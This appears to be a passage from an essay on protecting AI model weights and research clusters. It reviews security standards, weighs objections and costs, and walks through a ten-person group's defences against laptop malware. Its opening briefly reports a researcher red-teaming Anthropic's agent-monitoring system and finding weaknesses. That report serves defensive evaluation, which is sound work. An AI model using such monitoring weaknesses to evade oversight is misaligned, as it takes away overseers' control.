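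In a more specific test early in 2026, a researcher from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. The test covered the monitoring of agents, not the protection of weights from thieves.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 a tip alerted Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key to its models. The key had given access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within a day. Nobody took the weights, because the key only let its holders send requests to the model. This is a good reason to give researchers a service to query when they don't need the files.

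### Public standards since 2024

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which set out five security levels for different kinds of attacker. It gave the field a shared vocabulary, and Google still uses the report's levels as goals, but not its lists of specific measures. Several groups have since built on the report.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach the highest security level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project with more than 50 participants, including AI companies and data centre operators. In May 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a standard for security meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. They argue that such a standard must be designed around researchers'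 productivity and updated often.

RAND has extended its framework to algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to build and train a model. These insights spread through code, documents and conversations. Outbound limits protect them much less well than they protect weights, because a thief needs little bandwidth to take them. The five gigabytes of code that hackers claimed to have taken from Mistral would pass through a 10-megabit-per-second limit in a little over an hour.

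Government standards are further behind. NIST is adapting the catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies use into sets of controls for AI. One of the five proposed sets is for AI developers, and it is the most relevant to research clusters. The draft outline that NIST released in January 2026, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, covers only predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifies data. NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".

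The White House and leading developers reviewed a separate framework for evaluating AI models in August 2026, but the White House declined to publish it. In Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Universities and small companies therefore have no finished government checklist for this problem, and the developers' own documents are the best public guide.

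### Objections and replies

Security slows research, and AI developers admit it. OpenAI wrote in August that its new requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many projects were still paused. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in spring 2026 and stopped developing most new features. Both companies were rebuilding large systems already in use, so a small group would have less to do. The delays are harder to justify for controls that bring little benefit. Google argues that models useful for cyberattacks do not justify its higher security levels, partly because defenders can also use AI. RAND warns that overly strict government rules could shut out small firms. A group can avoid much of this burden by requiring two-person approval only for its most valuable weights and leaving small experimental models under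 ordinary project permissions.

Completely isolated networks may be too expensive even for a rich company. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that it doubted they would be feasible within one to two years. It planned to test a mock secure research environment first.

A training run may take three weeks, but a researcher's certificate expires after ten hours, so the job should have its own identity instead of using the researcher's certificate. It can then request a new storage credential every hour until it ends. CircleCI's OpenID Connect tokens, which expire after a build, apply the same idea. If the renewal service fails, the job cannot save its next checkpoint, so the program should keep a copy on the cluster's local disks and try again. An intruder inside the job can still use its credentials while it runs.

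**University groups often lack managed devices.** Many students own the laptops they work on, and a department may have no staff to manage them. A remote workspace suits these groups best, because it moves the credentials off the student's machine. They can also give everyone a hardware key and require a touch for each new connection. Even with both measures, malware on a personal laptop could still use an open session, so a university that holds sensitive model weights or medical data should buy a few dedicated laptops for the people who need access.

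A group that plans to publish its model weights needs to keep them secret only until release, so requiring two people to approve reading the files is probably a waste of time. It should still control who can write the final files, because an intruder who altered a checkpoint before release could affect everyone who downloaded it. Google's framework treats unauthorised changes to weights as a risk alongside theft. The group should also sign the files so that users can check that they are genuine, and it has to protect its private data, publishing accounts and computing budget.

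### A ten-person group before and after

Suppose ten researchers share a rented cluster. They have fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on a partner's confidential data, and its weights take up 140 gigabytes. Four of them work on their own laptops. Everyone has a permanent SSH key, and a single storage key that gives access to everything is in a shared password folder. Alerts go to a mailing list.

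On a Friday evening, malware infects one laptop. It copies the SSH key, then copies the storage key when the researcher next opens the password folder. The thief finds the model's location in the experiment tracker. The storage accepts the key from anywhere, so the thief copies the weights to a rented server in 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. If an alert goes out, each team member may assume that someone else is handling it. All ten people use the key recorded in the logs, so the logs do not show whose laptop to examine.

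The group then makes these changes. The times are rough assumptions for the first year.

| Change | How it works | Cost to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Managed laptops and hardware keys | The cluster refuses other computers | Four new laptops and twenty keys |
| Ten-hour logins | One SSO login each morning replaces SSH keys | 37 hours, at a minute per person per working day |
| Separate project storage, with checkpoints open only to jobs | The shared key disappears, and each job gets its own identity | Most of an 80-hour setup |
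| Two-person approval for copying the partner's model | Any of the ten can ask; three named people can approve | 50 hours, at six requests a week |
| Outbound block | Exports go through one transfer point, at up to 5 gigabytes per person per day | Part of the setup, plus delays for large datasets |
| A named person on duty | Large exports and unfamiliar destinations trigger a call | Most of 200 hours of upkeep, or four hours a week |

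The total is about 367 hours, or roughly 2% of the group's working time. For comparison, Anthropic had 5.2% of its staff in security and related jobs in May 2025.

The same malware now finds no SSH key or storage key. If it steals the SSO cookie, the cluster still refuses connections from the thief's own computer, so the thief has to work through the infected laptop. From there, the thief can read the researcher's code and project results and start jobs. One of those jobs could read the model's weights, but the outbound block stops it from sending them anywhere except the transfer point. At 5 gigabytes a day, the full weights would take 28 days to send. A version shrunk to half a byte per parameter, about 35 gigabytes, would take seven, which gives the person on duty a week to respond instead of 19 minutes. The logs also show which account was used.

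Two-person approval also makes a thief less likely to succeed in copying the file openly. If each of the ten laptops has an independent 5% chance of infection in a year, the chance that at least one is infected is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Before the changes, one infected laptop was enough. Afterwards the thief needs an approver's laptop and at least one other, and the chance of that is about 4.8%. The real figure would be higher, because a poisoned package can infect several colleagues in one day, and a thief with a single account can send a plausible request to an approver who is in a hurry.

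If the group had only a week, it should remove the shared storage key, block outbound traffic and put one person on duty. Those changes deal with the 19-minute theft, and none requires new laptops. The group would still depend on its cloud provider, whose staff and systems can reach the machines, as Fireworks AI's second breach showed.
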